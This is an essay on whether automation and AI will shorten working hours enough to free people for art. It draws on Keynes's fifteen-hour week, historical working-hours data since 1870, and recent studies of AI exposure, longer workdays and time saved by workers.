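# Would Shorter Working Hours from Automation Free People to Make Art? The Historical Evidence

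## The hope of free time for art and the steps it depends on

People have hoped since at least the nineteenth century that machines would do enough of the necessary work to leave everyone time for art and learning. If a machine lets a workshop make the same goods in half the hours, the workers could go home at noon, and some would spend the afternoon painting or playing the fiddle. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived this hope but also weakened it, because the systems that might shorten office work can also produce pictures, songs and novels.

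In October 2026, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos told Fox News that some people will decide "I can support my family working three days a week" (Fore 2026, *Jeff Bezos says a 3-day workweek and more single-income households*). Joanna Maciejewska, a science-fiction and fantasy author in Virginia, wrote in a post of 29 March 2024 (copied on the blog of the Dutch web specialist Hidde de Vries) that she wanted AI to take over the housework "so that I can do art and writing", and complained that AI companies were pushing the reverse. The post drew nearly three million views in under a week, according to Upworthy's *author explains why ai should do mundane jobs instead of art*. The hope that automation will free people to make art depends on both the shorter week on sufficient pay that Bezos described and the arrangement Maciejewska wanted, in which machines do the chores and people make the art.

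### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

The most famous attempt to join them is *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, by the British economist John Maynard Keynes (1930). Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, says that Keynes first meant it as an after-dinner talk for schoolboys. Pecchi and Piga, in *Revisiting Keynes*, a 2008 collection of replies by economists, trace it from a first version in early 1928, through talks to student societies, to a lecture in Madrid in June 1930. Keynes published it that October in *The Nation & Athenaeum*, a London weekly, after the Depression had begun.

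Keynes reckoned that the ordinary person's standard of living had hardly changed for some four thousand years before 1700. Then capital began to accumulate and inventions began to arrive. Capital that grows by 2 per cent a year multiplies about sevenfold in a century, and he put the yearly gain in technical efficiency at more than 1 per cent. From this he predicted that living standards in what he called the progressive countries would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. That requires only modest growth, since 1.4 per cent a year gives a fourfold rise in a century and 2.1 per cent gives an eightfold rise.

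Being richer would not by itself make anyone stop work, so Keynes needed an argument about wants. He distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have (a dry house, enough to eat), from relative needs, which they feel only because meeting them brings superiority over others (a bigger house than next door's). He thought relative needs might have no limit, but that absolute needs did, and that once people had met them they would turn their energy to "non-economic purposes". Much of the later debate over the essay is about this step, because people who always want something more have a reason to go on working.

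Keynes gave the name "technological unemployment" to the job losses that occur when labour-saving methods spread faster than people find new uses for labour, and he called it a temporary phase. He expected little work to remain by the end of the hundred years he was forecasting, and he proposed sharing it as widely as possible, in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. He thought three hours a day would satisfy the "old Adam" in most people, meaning the ingrained need to be doing something. Rationing work this way was meant to put off the harder problem of leisure. Economists have mostly judged him right about income and wrong about hours.

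Keynes quoted the epitaph of an old cleaner who looked forward to doing nothing for ever in heaven, where she would listen to the singing but take no part in it. He remarked that life would be tolerable only for those who did take part, "and how few of us can sing!" He thought the idle rich of his own day, who already had such leisure, had "failed disastrously" at filling their time, and he half expected a general nervous breakdown when everyone else gained it too. But he believed that, with practice, people would do better than the rich had.

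Later writers tend to make Keynes's essay sound more artistic than it is. Pecchi and Piga describe people free for "arts, leisure, and poetry", and Spencer (2024), in *AI, automation and the lightening of work*, also mentions painting. Keynes wrote of "the art of life itself", the ability to enjoy things directly. The emphasis on poetry comes more from his friends in the Bloomsbury Group, a circle of writers and critics that included Virginia Woolf. Pecchi and Piga trace his picture of the good society to that circle.

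### Older versions and a dissent

Karl Marx set out both the hope and an objection to it in notebooks he filled in 1858, now published as the *Grundrisse* (1993 edition). Free time had always belonged to a few, he wrote, and machinery could give "disposable time" to everyone because it cuts the labour that each product takes. But an employer buys the machine to gain more of what Marx called surplus labour, the work a man does beyond what covers his own keep. Suppose a man works ten hours a day, six for his keep and four for the employer. If a new machine lets him cover his keep in three hours, he could go home after seven and leave the employer as well off as before. Instead, the employer keeps him for ten hours and gets seven hours of surplus labour.

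Marx wrote in the *Grundrisse* that capital cuts necessary labour "quite unintentionally", and that workers would benefit only once they controlled the surplus themselves. The "artistic, scientific etc. development of the individuals in the time set free" would follow. The blog Angry Bear reprints this last passage in *Socially Ambivalent Labour Time I*.

The designer William Morris, in his 1884 lecture *Useful Work versus Useless Toil*, wanted machines to do the unattractive labour and the remaining work to be a pleasure in itself. Oscar Wilde, in *The Soul of Man under Socialism* (1891), wanted machines to do all the dull work so that people could make beautiful things, read them, or simply look at the world. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, in his 1932 essay *In Praise of Idleness*, complained much as Marx had that society was using technology to extend work when it could have reduced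 it. As Spencer reads him, Russell wanted idleness to give people time for creative activities of their own choosing, and he thought they would need an education that prepared them for it.

Some economists do not want automation to cut working hours. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, whose book *Power and Progress* (2023) is Spencer's main target, argue that good jobs give people recognition and purpose that a cheque cannot replace. They would rather AI made workers more useful than replaced them. Spencer answers that norms can change, that people may come to find self-worth outside a job, and that automation should both shorten work and improve what is left of it. Both views depend on guesses about whether people would adapt.

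### The three-day week and the 40 per cent

Today the hope comes largely from people who run large companies. In *AI will not give you Fridays off*, Schawbel (2026) collects several of their predictions to dispute them. JPMorgan CEO Jamie Dimon expects a workweek of three and a half or four days within a few decades. The financier Anthony Scaramucci says three or four days, and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates has suggested two. Dimon also expects higher incomes, according to Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan CEO Jamie Dimon predicts shorter workweeks, higher incomes* (2026). Burleigh reports in *Zoom's CEO agrees with Bill Gates, Jensen Huang, and Jamie Dimon* that Eric Yuan, who runs the video-call company Zoom, expects a three-day week for people who keep their jobs but concedes that some jobs will disappear.

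Bezos comes closest to explaining how the days off would arise. In his account, workers would earn enough to choose fewer days, or one partner in a couple would stop working, and employers would then have to compete for the people still willing to work. He has a financial stake in the technology, including an AI start-up he co-runs, which launched with $6.2 billion. Murray-Sterzel (2026), in *Jeff Bezos predicts AI could let families live on one paycheck*, adds that his forecast depends on the savings reaching employees. She also cites Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic and warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent.

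Forecasts as far apart as these might still describe the same amount of work. The economist Alex Tabarrok of George Mason University made this point in *AI, Unemployment and Work*, an April 2026 post on his blog, Marginal Revolution. If 100 people each work 40 hours a week and AI cuts their total from 4,000 hours to 2,400, 60 of them could keep their full week while 40 lose their jobs, which is 40 per cent unemployment. Or all 100 could work 24 hours, a three-day week. Tabarrok calls the two outcomes the same "to a first approximation" and concludes that the difference between catastrophe and wonderland is how the work is distributed. He thinks governments have more control over that than over how AI changes the total, and he suggests an AI dividend and extra public holidays.

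The equivalence covers hours but not pay. At $25 an hour, a 40-hour week pays $1,000 and a 24-hour week pays $600. To keep earning $1,000, workers would need about $41.70 an hour, a rise of two thirds, so nearly all the gain from the machines would have to go to them. A shorter week also won't spread the remaining jobs around if they require training that two workers in five lack. Tabarrok grants that AI may make some people unemployable, but finds that harder to defend than the idea that it will make many people more productive, including the less skilled.

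He also told Lichtenberg (2026), in *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*, that less work could mean a longer retirement, a longer childhood or more holidays as easily as a shorter week. The difference matters to people who hope to make art, because a shorter week would give them free time during their working lives, while a longer retirement would give it to them only in old age.

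### Four steps, each of which can fail

For automation to lead to more art, machines must save time, that time must become time off, people must keep an income, and they must use the time off to make art. Any one of these steps can fail even if the others succeed.

Productivity means output per hour worked. A baker who shapes 20 loaves an hour needs six hours to shape 120. With a better machine she shapes 30 an hour and needs four hours, so her productivity has risen by half and she has saved two hours. Some machines save no work and only shift it to someone else. Acemoglu and Johnson give the example of the self-service checkout, which Spencer repeats. In their account, it is no more productive than a cashier, and the customer now does the scanning for free.

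The baker may still not go home two hours early. If the owner can sell 180 loaves, he may prefer to have her bake for six hours as before. Whether she gets a share of the gain, as pay or time off, then depends largely on her bargaining power. Her hours also depend on what she wants. Economists describe two opposite effects. The income effect leads people to work less when they are richer. If an aunt leaves the baker $100 a week for life, she may give up her Saturday shift because she can afford to. The substitution effect leads people to work more when hourly pay rises, because each free hour costs more in lost pay. If her wage goes from $20 to $30 an hour, skipping a four-hour Saturday shift costs her $120 instead of $80, and she may decide to keep it. A pay rise sets off both effects, and theory alone does not settle which will be stronger. Keynes assumed the income effect would be. The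 economists Gary Becker and Luis Rayo, in Pecchi and Piga's collection, suspect that he had been watching English gentlemen who lived on income from property and so felt little of the substitution effect.

Suppose six bakers work there, and the new method cuts their combined labour from 36 hours a day to 24. All six could work four hours, or the owner could dismiss two and keep the other four on six hours. The second outcome is displacement, the loss of jobs to machines, and it leaves two people with free time but no wage. The economist Robert Solow, in the same collection, considered the extreme case in which machines do almost all production. Wages' share of income would then approach zero, and workers could live only if they owned some of the machines. Pecchi and Piga fault Keynes for overlooking this, since he assumed that wages would rise with technical progress.

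Even if the baker gets Fridays off on full pay, she may not use the time to make art. She may spend it on home production, the unpaid work of cooking, cleaning, repairs and care, which includes painting the hallway. Leisure is the waking time left after paid work, home production and personal care. Someone who sleeps eight hours a night has 112 waking hours a week. If 40 go to the job, 20 to the house and 12 to washing, dressing and the like, 40 remain. A creative hobby is the part of that leisure spent making art, music, writing or crafts by choice and not mainly for pay. Painting a landscape or singing in a choir counts, but listening to a choir does not, so Keynes's charwoman, who does not sing, has plenty of leisure but no creative hobby.

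The losses at each step multiply. In an invented example, a machine saves a worker 16 hours a week, and half of them become time off. If chores and children take half of that time off and she spends a tenth of the rest painting, she paints for 24 minutes a week.

Automating Maciejewska's laundry and dishes would involve fewer steps. No employer controls the time a machine saves her at home, and nobody loses a wage unless the household used to pay a cleaner. Only the first and last steps remain. The machine has to save her time, and she has to spend it writing.

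## How far working hours have fallen since 1870

Workers have had better machines in almost every decade since the 1870s, so the history of their hours is a long test of whether saved time becomes time off. Huberman and Minns (2007), in *The times they are not changin'*, pieced together working hours for fourteen countries, eleven of them in Europe, from 1870 to 2000. Some of their figures for annual hours per worker, the hours an average worker puts in over a whole year, are these:

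| | 1870 | 1913 | 1929 | 1950 | 1973 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,096 | 2,900 | 2,316 | 2,008 | 1,942 | 1,878 |
| Germany | 3,284 | 2,723 | 2,128 | 2,372 | 1,808 | 1,463 |
| United Kingdom | 2,755 | 2,656 | 2,257 | 2,112 | 1,919 | 1,653 |
| Average of 14 countries | 3,131 | 2,750 | 2,230 | 2,132 | 1,874 | 1,627 |

In 1870, American workers worked the equivalent of about 60 hours a week, every week of the year. By 2000, annual working hours had fallen by 39 per cent in the United States, 40 per cent in the United Kingdom and 55 per cent in Germany.

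The fall was uneven. Average annual hours in the fourteen countries fell by about nine a year between 1870 and 1913, but in some countries they rose for part of that period. Between 1870 and 1900 they rose slightly in Italy and from 2,845 to 3,102 in Canada. From 1913 to 1929 the average fell by 520 hours, more than 32 a year, as strikes and laws brought the eight-hour day to much of the industrial world. During the Depression American employers shared out the available work, and by 1938 annual hours there had fallen to 1,756, fewer than in any later year that Huberman and Minns report. By 1950 they were back above 2,000.

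Working hours in Europe kept falling after 1950. Over the next half century, the working year shortened by 909 hours in Germany and 459 in Britain. In the United States it shortened by only 130 hours, all of it by 1980, when the working year was 1,853 hours.

Much of Europe's gain in free time came as holidays. In 2000 German workers had 42.5 days off a year in vacations and public holidays, up from 13 in 1870, while Americans had 20, up from 4. Huberman and Minns attribute almost half of the gap in annual hours between the two countries in 2000 to these extra days off, only about 5 per cent to the shorter German week, and the rest to differences in who works. A full-time German worker therefore had weeks more holiday than an American one but not many more free evenings.

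### Weak points in the long series

For the years before 1913, Huberman and Minns relied on surveys of individual workplaces that the US Department of Labor compiled in 1900. Where they had no independent figure for 1913, they projected the 1870 to 1900 trend forward, so the starting point of the steep fall after 1913 is partly an estimate. To estimate annual hours for 1929 and 1938, they multiplied weekly hours by weeks worked, after subtracting holidays and days absent. Some governments may have reported legal hours and others the hours people actually worked.

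The method changes in 1950. Up to 1938 the figures cover full-time production workers outside farming. From 1950 Huberman and Minns use a database from the University of Groningen and the Conference Board, a business research group. It divides all the hours worked in a country by the number of people working, including part-timers, office staff and farmers. To check whether the two sets of figures were comparable, they calculated Denmark's 1950 figure both ways and found a difference of only 17 hours. By 2000 the difference was 161 hours, because more women had taken jobs and part-time work had spread.

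Growth in part-time work can lower average hours even when no one's hours are cut. If a firm with ten people who each work 1,800 hours a year hires two part-timers at 900 hours each, its average falls from 1,800 to 1,650, although the original ten work as much as before. Some of the decline since 1950 is of this kind. A popular chart of the long trend, Our World in Data's *Working hours per worker* (2025), also joins two sources, using Huberman and Minns up to 1938 and the Penn World Table afterwards.

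The early American figures are probably also too high for the workforce as a whole. In their reconstruction of a century of American time use, Ramey and Francis (2009) put the average working week in 1900 at 53 hours. Huberman and Minns's figure, for production workers, is 59. Farm and government workers made up 40 per cent of the American workforce in 1900 and averaged 46 and 36 hours a week respectively. Leaving these workers out at the start of the century but counting them at the end exaggerates the fall. Ramey and Francis still find that the working week shrank by more than a quarter, to less than 38 hours in 2005.

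### The figures since 1985

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, publishes its own yearly figures on working hours. According to the OECD's *Hours worked*, they cover employees and the self-employed, full-time and part-time, and include unpaid overtime and second jobs but not holidays or sick leave. The figures below up to 2024 come from *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), a table by the Japanese labour research institute JILPT, and those for 2025 come from Financial News' *South Korea's annual working hours last year totaled 1,833* (2026).

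| | 1985 | 2000 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,882 | 1,880 | 1,796 | 1,800 |
| Germany | 1,666 | 1,465 | 1,331 | 1,332 |
| United Kingdom | 1,613 | 1,526 | 1,512 | 1,533 |
| France | 1,654 | 1,542 | 1,491 | 1,498 |
| Japan | 2,093 | 1,821 | 1,617 | 1,598 |

The average American's working year shortened by 86 hours between 1985 and 2024, or about an hour and forty minutes a week, after four decades of personal computers, the internet and industrial robots. It shortened by 335 hours in Germany and 476 in Japan. But the European decline has also slowed. British hours were no lower in 2025 than in 2000, allowing for small revisions between data releases, and Swedish hours rose from 1,401 in 1985 to 1,431 in 2024. Among large economies, South Korea had the fastest recent fall, from 2,163 hours per worker in 2010 to 1,833 in 2025.

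The OECD warns that these figures are suitable for tracking one country over time but not for comparing levels between countries, because governments collect and calculate them differently. Huberman and Minns's estimates for 2000 are within two hours of the OECD's for the United States and Germany, but the two sources differ by 127 hours for the United Kingdom, which is more than three full-time weeks. Newspapers still compare countries. The Korea Times' *S. Korea's yearly working hours fall by 32 hours last year* (2026) reports that South Koreans work 501 hours a year more than Germans, and Financial News converts that into 63 extra days at work. Koreans almost certainly do work longer, but the 63 days is only a rough figure.

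### British men's hours over a lifetime

Annual hours leave out the years in which people do not work, and people now have more of those years. Crafts therefore restated Keynes's prediction in terms of a whole lifetime. He compared a British man aged 20 in 1931 with one aged 20 in 2011, calculating how many waking hours each could expect to have left and how many of those he would spend in paid work.

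Sixteen waking hours a day come to 5,844 a year. In 1931 a 20-year-old man could expect to live another 47.1 years, 4.7 of them in retirement. He would work for 42.4 years at 2,500 hours a year, or about 106,000 hours in total, which left about 169,000 waking hours for leisure and home production. In 2011 a man of the same age could expect to live another 59.4 years, 16.4 of them in retirement. He would work slightly longer, for 43 years, but at 1,840 hours a year, or about 79,000 hours in total. That left about 268,000 waking hours for leisure and home production, 58 per cent more than in 1931.

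Retirement accounts for 69 per cent of that gain. Before retirement, time outside paid work rose by only 21 per cent, and more than half of that rise came from holidays, which grew from an average of 2.2 weeks a year to 5.8. Crafts attributes 8.8 of the 11.7 extra years of retirement to longer life expectancy and the rest to men stopping work sooner. Longer lives therefore contributed the largest part of the gain, and shorter working hours contributed much less.

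Some of the 58 per cent rise is also housework. Crafts could measure men's home production only from the 1970s, using British time diaries in which people recorded what they did through a whole day, so he had to guess the figure for 1931. His central guess is that men then did half as much as in 1971, about 249 hours a year. By 2011 they did about 715, a rise he links to married women taking jobs (10 per cent of them had one in 1931 and 49 per cent in 1971). On his central guess, lifetime leisure excluding home production rose by 42 per cent. The rise is 37 per cent if men in 1931 did a quarter as much home production as in 1971, and 48 per cent if they did three quarters as much.

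In the central estimate, leisure before retirement grew by less than 8 per cent over the eighty years. Spread over a career, that is about three and a half to four more hours a week. Crafts counts washing, dressing and meals as leisure, so not all of that time was necessarily available for making art. A man with a job did not have much more time to write a novel in 2011 than his grandfather had.

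Crafts also estimated what Keynes would have forecast over a lifetime, assuming a fifteen-hour week, retirement at 65 and the modest gains in life expectancy that demographers of the 1930s foresaw. The estimate is 53 per cent more leisure and home production together, which British men have already exceeded, and 56.5 per cent more leisure alone, which they have not. The comparison slightly overstates progress since 1931 because Crafts's figures assume that death rates and retirement habits stay as they were in the year in question, which was too pessimistic for 1931. Based on what later happened to those men, and projections for the younger ones, expected retirement has increased by 8 years, not 11.7. Crafts does not make the calculation for women.

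Crafts argues that long retirements also help to keep the working week long, because people have to save for them. One of his examples is a man with a pension of two thirds of his final salary who is considering going half-time at 55. He would lose five years' pay by 65 and then half his pension for the rest of his life. The total loss is 8.8 years of full pay at the life expectancy of 1931, and 11 years at that of 2011. The economic historian Robert Skidelsky and the philosopher Edward Skidelsky have objected that it is a mistake to concentrate so much leisure at an age when people may be less able to enjoy it. Crafts replies with British surveys from 2011 to 2015, in which people of 65 and 70 reported more satisfaction with their lives than people of any age between 20 and 65.

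### Hours per person and leisure in the United States

If more people take jobs, hours per worker can fall while a country does as much paid work as ever, as happened in the United States. Ramey and Francis measured hours per person, counting people without jobs as working zero hours. They defined leisure as what remained of the 168-hour week after paid work, school, home production, commuting, and 77 hours of sleep and personal care.

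| Hours per week, by age | Paid work, 1900 and 2005 | Home production, 1900 and 2005 | Leisure, 1900 and 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 17 | 20.7 and 2.9 | 12.3 and 7.5 | 49.0 and 54.0 |
| 25 to 54 | 29.6 and 31.3 | 26.0 and 24.3 | 32.5 and 32.2 |
| 65 and over | 19.3 and 4.2 | 21.8 and 24.7 | 47.9 and 61.7 |
| Everyone 14 and over | 27.7 and 23.0 | 22.8 and 22.2 | 36.9 and 40.6 |

Among people aged 25 to 54, men's paid work fell from 49 hours a week to 37 and women's rose from 8 to 26, and the two changes cancelled out. Women did 19 fewer hours of home production a week, and men did nearly 14 more. Teenagers did almost 18 fewer hours of paid work but spent almost that much more time in class and on homework. Older people gained the most leisure, nearly 14 hours a week.

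Ramey and Francis reach much the same conclusion as Crafts about leisure over a lifetime. An American born in 2000 can expect about 143,000 hours of leisure after the age of 14, 49 per cent more than one born in 1890. But leisure rose only from 23.5 to 25.6 per cent of all the hours in those years, so most of the gain comes from living longer.

The early figures are uncertain. No representative sample of Americans kept time diaries in 1900, so Ramey and Francis extrapolate from small studies that began in 1912, many of them of housewives. When they changed all their doubtful assumptions in the same direction, their estimate of leisure in the first two decades of the century fell by three hours a week, which would nearly double the later gain. NBER's *Where Did All the Leisure Go?* summarises an earlier draft of their paper, which found no gain in leisure since 1900.

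*Measuring Trends in Leisure*, by Aguiar and Hurst (working paper 2006, journal version 2007), found much larger gains in leisure than Ramey and Francis did. It linked five American diary surveys taken between 1965 and 2003, included only adults aged 21 to 65 who had not retired, and adjusted for changes in age, education and parenthood. On its preferred measure, men gained 7.9 hours of leisure a week and women 6.0. Men did less paid work. Women did more, but their home production fell by about 11 hours a week, which more than offset the increase. Aguiar and Hurst compared the gains to an extra five to ten weeks of holiday a year. In Ramey and Francis's figures, which cover everyone over 14, leisure in 2005 was less than an hour a week above its 1960 level.

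The two pairs of economists were partly measuring different people. Aguiar and Hurst pointed out that Ramey and Francis did not adjust for the changing make-up of the population. But Ramey and Francis still found a smaller gain in leisure than Aguiar and Hurst did among people aged 18 to 64 alone. In *How Much has Leisure Really Increased Since 1965?* (2007), Ramey went through the diary categories to find out why.

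About half of the apparent fall in Americans' paid work between 1965 and 2003 came from a change in how surveys classified lunch breaks. The 1965 survey had a separate code for meals and breaks at work, which Aguiar and Hurst counted as work. The 2003 survey coded lunch breaks as eating and drinking, which several of their measures count as leisure. Americans spent 2.3 hours a week on these breaks in 1965, and treating them the same way in every year cut the fall in paid work from 4.5 hours a week to 2.2. Yard work caused a similar problem. Until 1993, raking leaves was coded as home maintenance, but the 2003 survey grouped it with gardening and pets, which Aguiar and Hurst treated as leisure, and time in that category rose from 0.6 hours a week to 1.7.

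The rest of the disagreement is about what counts as leisure. Ramey wanted to count basic child care as home production, partly because parents can pay someone else to do it and partly because Americans in a 1985 survey rated it less enjoyable than paid work. On a scale from 0 to 10, they gave child care 6.4, paid work 7, playing with children 8.8, and art and music 9. Aguiar and Hurst kept child care separate from housework because hardly anyone pays others to bring up their children entirely. They also suspected that the 2003 survey had exaggerated the time parents spend on child care.

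With Ramey's changes, the gain in leisure since 1965 is between one and four hours a week for men and between three and five for women. Her corrections for lunch and yard work are hard to dispute, since they only make the categories consistent. How to classify child care is a matter of judgement, and counting it as leisure gives an estimate somewhat closer to Aguiar and Hurst's.

The two sides are closer on timing. The economist John Quiggin pointed out in a blog post (Quiggin 2007) that most of the increase in leisure in Aguiar and Hurst's figures came between 1965 and 1975, with little change on most measures after 1985. On one of Ramey's corrected measures, which counts sleep and meals as leisure, Americans had nearly two hours less leisure a week in 2003 than in 1975. In Ramey and Francis's series, leisure for people aged 25 to 54 peaked at 37 hours a week in 1980 and was back at its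 1900 level by 2005. Any leisure that working-age Americans gained came before the personal computer reached most offices.

### "Hours never fell" and "technology always brings leisure"

The German working year has shrunk by more than half since 1870. In the United States, even the smallest long-run estimate, from Ramey and Francis, shows the working week falling by more than a quarter since 1900. These declines are hard to reconcile with the claim that machines have never shortened working hours, but the claim has some support among Americans aged 25 to 54. Taken together, they do about as much paid work and have about as much leisure as in 1900, because women's paid work has replaced the hours that men gave up.

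The evidence is even weaker for the opposite claim, that technology always brings leisure. By the time Ramey and Francis wrote, American output per hour was 9.2 times its level in 1900, but leisure had risen by only 10 per cent. Since 1930, the year of Keynes's essay, output per hour had grown 5.6 times and leisure by 3 per cent. Canadians worked longer hours as their country grew richer between 1870 and 1900. Technology was not so different in 1913 and 1929, yet hours fell faster between those years than at any time before or since.

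The reason hours fall has also changed. According to Fusion Magazine's *America is Still Working* (2024), which tracks annual working hours per American adult since 1890, hours per adult fell by 22 per cent between 1915 and 1959, entirely because people with jobs worked shorter hours. Output per hour tripled in those years. Between 1969 and 2019 it grew more slowly, at 1.6 per cent a year, but still more than doubled, yet the working week was about as long in 2019 as in 1969. Hours per adult rose by 11 per cent between 1979 and 2000 as women worked more. They then fell by 7 per cent by 2019 because fewer adults had jobs, while those with jobs worked as long as before.

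## What happens to the time that machines save at work

Suppose an insurance company employs ten clerks, and each writes eight letters in an eight-hour day. An AI tool cuts the time per letter from 60 minutes to 48. A clerk can now finish the week's 40 letters in 32 hours, so everyone could take Fridays off and the company would send out as many letters as before.

Like the bakery's owner, the company could instead raise the daily target to ten letters, or dismiss two clerks and have the other eight write the same 80 letters. At $30 an hour, the wages for each letter have fallen from $30 to $24, so the company can also pass the gain to customers through lower prices. If the target stays at eight letters, the clerks may spend the spare hour and a half chatting or reading the news, which economists call on-the-job leisure, or slack.

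What happens to the saved time depends largely on who sets the target and how much that person knows. A manager who logs every letter will soon notice that letters take 48 minutes and will probably raise the target, but without a log the manager may not find out for a long time, since the clerks have little reason to mention it.

If a rival insurer buys the same tool and lowers its prices, the company will struggle to pay five days' wages for a four-day week, because its letters would still cost $30 each. But if the clerks can easily find work elsewhere, the company may have to offer them better pay or shorter hours to keep them.

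### The contract between employer and worker

Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) set out a formal version of this problem in *AI and the Extended Workday*, starting from a 1987 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. In that model, an employer wants effort from a worker but can see only output, which depends on the worker's effort, on how much each bit of effort produces, and on luck. Holmström and Milgrom showed that the best contract under these conditions pays a fixed sum plus a share of output, such as $400 a week plus 10 per cent of sales for a shop assistant.

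A larger share gives the assistant more reason to work hard, but it also exposes her to bad luck, such as a week of rain that keeps customers away. The employer therefore offers a smaller share if sales depend heavily on luck, if she dislikes risk, or if extra effort wears her out quickly. The employer then sets the fixed sum so that the whole package is just enough to keep her from taking her best alternative. Economists call the value of that alternative her reservation utility.

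AI can change the hours of a salesperson who earns a share of her sales. If a tool helps her sell more per hour, each hour earns her more and she works longer. If the tool replaces her skills, an extra hour is worth less and she works less. Monitoring software helps her employer tell effort from luck, so the employer can offer her a larger share at less risk to her, and she again works longer. But if rival shops would now also pay her more, her higher income leads her to work less. Jiang and colleagues add this income effect to the basic model.

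In their data, working hours stand in for effort. That is a simplification, because a clerk can work harder without staying later.

### Longer days in jobs exposed to AI

Jiang and colleagues tested the model with the American Time Use Survey diaries of 124,385 people aged 16 to 65 from 2004 to 2023. They left out the technology sector because its workers build AI as well as use it. To measure how exposed each occupation was to AI, they had one of OpenAI's GPT models compare descriptions of the occupation's tasks with about 9,000 influential AI patents. They then ranked the occupations for each year, with computer systems managers and management analysts near the top and barbers, dancers and meat packers near the bottom.

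People in an occupation three quarters of the way up this ranking worked 2.25 hours a week more than similar people in one a quarter of the way up, and had 1.55 hours less leisure. But management analysts may well have worked longer hours than barbers before AI affected either job. When Jiang and colleagues controlled for fixed differences between occupations, the gap in work shrank to 1.15 hours a week, which is the more convincing estimate.

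They found a larger effect after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Between 2022 and 2023, the same step up a ranking of exposure to generative AI was associated with 3.75 more hours of work and 3.85 fewer hours of leisure a week. They argue that the new technology probably caused the change, because few people foresaw when it would arrive.

An effect that large is hard to believe after one year, since it is more than a tenth of the sample's average working week of 35.2 hours. If a third of the people in the more exposed jobs took up ChatGPT in 2023 and nobody in the less exposed jobs did, each user would have had to work about 11 extra hours a week to produce the result. The estimate also comes from about 8,100 people who each described a single day, and its margin of error runs from roughly one hour to more than six. Something else may have changed for office workers in those months,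 such as employers calling them back from home.

The ranking compares occupations within the same year, so it can't show whether AI lengthened the average American's working week. Average exposure to AI rose about fourfold over the two decades the diaries cover, while American hours per worker gradually fell, according to the OECD.

Almost all the lost leisure was time away from screens, especially relaxing, socialising and travelling. Time spent on television, games and recreational computing barely changed. Off-screen leisure also includes hobbies such as painting.

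Jiang and colleagues also checked whether people were working longer because they had taken over the tasks of dismissed coworkers. They found no clear link between an occupation's exposure and its employment up to 2023, and no rise in involuntary departures. This explanation is therefore unlikely for the period they studied, but their findings don't cover the layoffs that followed.

### Monitoring and competition

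The pandemic let Jiang and colleagues test the part of their model about monitoring. In 2020 millions of people began working from home, and employers bought software to monitor them. The researchers used the GPT model to score 65 occupations that people could do from home by how much AI surveillance could help an employer direct, evaluate or discipline the worker. After 2020, moving from a quarter to three quarters of the way up this ranking was associated with 2.2 more hours of work a week. Self-employed people showed no such increase, as the researchers' model predicts, because no employer is watching them.

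The comparison with the self-employed makes this the paper's most persuasive causal test, because a general change in home-based jobs, such as working through the time once spent commuting, should have affected both groups. But the score measures what surveillance software could do in a job, whether or not any employer installed it. Also, only about a tenth of the people surveyed were self-employed, so a modest effect among them would be easy to miss.

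Workers with more bargaining power had smaller increases in hours. Jiang and colleagues ranked occupations by how far AI complements workers instead of replacing them, and found that a typical step up the ranking was associated with 2.8 more working hours a week. Where employers had the most trouble filling vacancies, the increase was 2.9 hours smaller, a difference about as large as the average effect. Where jobs were spread among more employers, the increase was only 0.75 hours smaller, a difference that could be due to chance.

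Competition for customers seems to matter less. In industries where a few firms make most of the sales, working hours rose by 1.55 hours less, perhaps because those firms keep more of the gain and have more to share. When Jiang and colleagues instead measured how distinctive firms' products were, the difference was 0.6 hours and not statistically significant.

Workers got some of the money. Hourly pay was 0.34 per cent higher for each percentile higher a job stood in the ranking of complementary jobs. Employers also gained, as each extra weekly hour of predicted work per employee went with a return on assets about a quarter of a percentage point higher. On the jobs site Glassdoor, complaints about surveillance were about 9 per cent more common in the more exposed jobs. Overall job ratings were only 0.026 points lower on a five-point scale, so people were at most a little less satisfied.

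A lecturer at the University of Essex explains long hours differently in an article republished by the technology site Stuff. The lecturer argues that when managers can't easily measure what people produce, they reward those who stay late. Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI then stay later to look committed, but everyone else does the same, so nobody gains an advantage. If so, better measurement should shorten the day, because managers would no longer need to judge people by their hours. Jiang and colleagues' model predicts the opposite, and their results on surveillance support that prediction. They also found no increase in complaints about job insecurity in exposed occupations, which counts against fear as the main cause, at least up to 2023.

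### Saved time that stays at the office

Exposure measures what AI could do in a job, so economists have to ask workers what happens when they use it. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025 for the Bank of Korea, the country's central bank. They asked workers how AI had changed the time each task took and how much they now produced, counting their earlier output as 100.

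Workers who had used generative AI in the previous week reported that it cut their working time by 3.8 per cent, about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Averaged over all workers, including non-users, the saving was 1.4 per cent. About half the users saved almost no time, and a small group saved more than 20 per cent. Problem-solving and data analysis sped up most, by 11.8 per cent, while handling customer complaints was among the few tasks that took longer.

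The people who saved the most time did not increase their output more than others. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Suh and Oh conclude that workers kept the saved time mainly as slack. They suggest that many salaried workers have a fixed quota, so finishing faster gets them a break but no extra pay. Workers who saved time were also more satisfied with their jobs, even when their output had not changed.

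The explanation is plausible, but Suh and Oh did not test it by comparing workers who have quotas with workers who don't. People are also poor at recalling how long a task took before they had a tool, and random errors in their answers push a correlation towards zero. Slack also accounts for only part of the saved time. Its share of users' working day rose by 1.3 percentage points, but it would have risen by about three points or more if they had turned all of the saved time into slack. The rest may have gone into other tasks.

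For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including accountants, teachers and software developers. Among chatbot users, 85 per cent had put saved time into other job tasks, and about 30 per cent had spent more time on the same task. Fewer than 10 per cent had taken extra breaks or leisure. Respondents could evidently give more than one answer, and some may not have wanted to admit to idling in an official survey.

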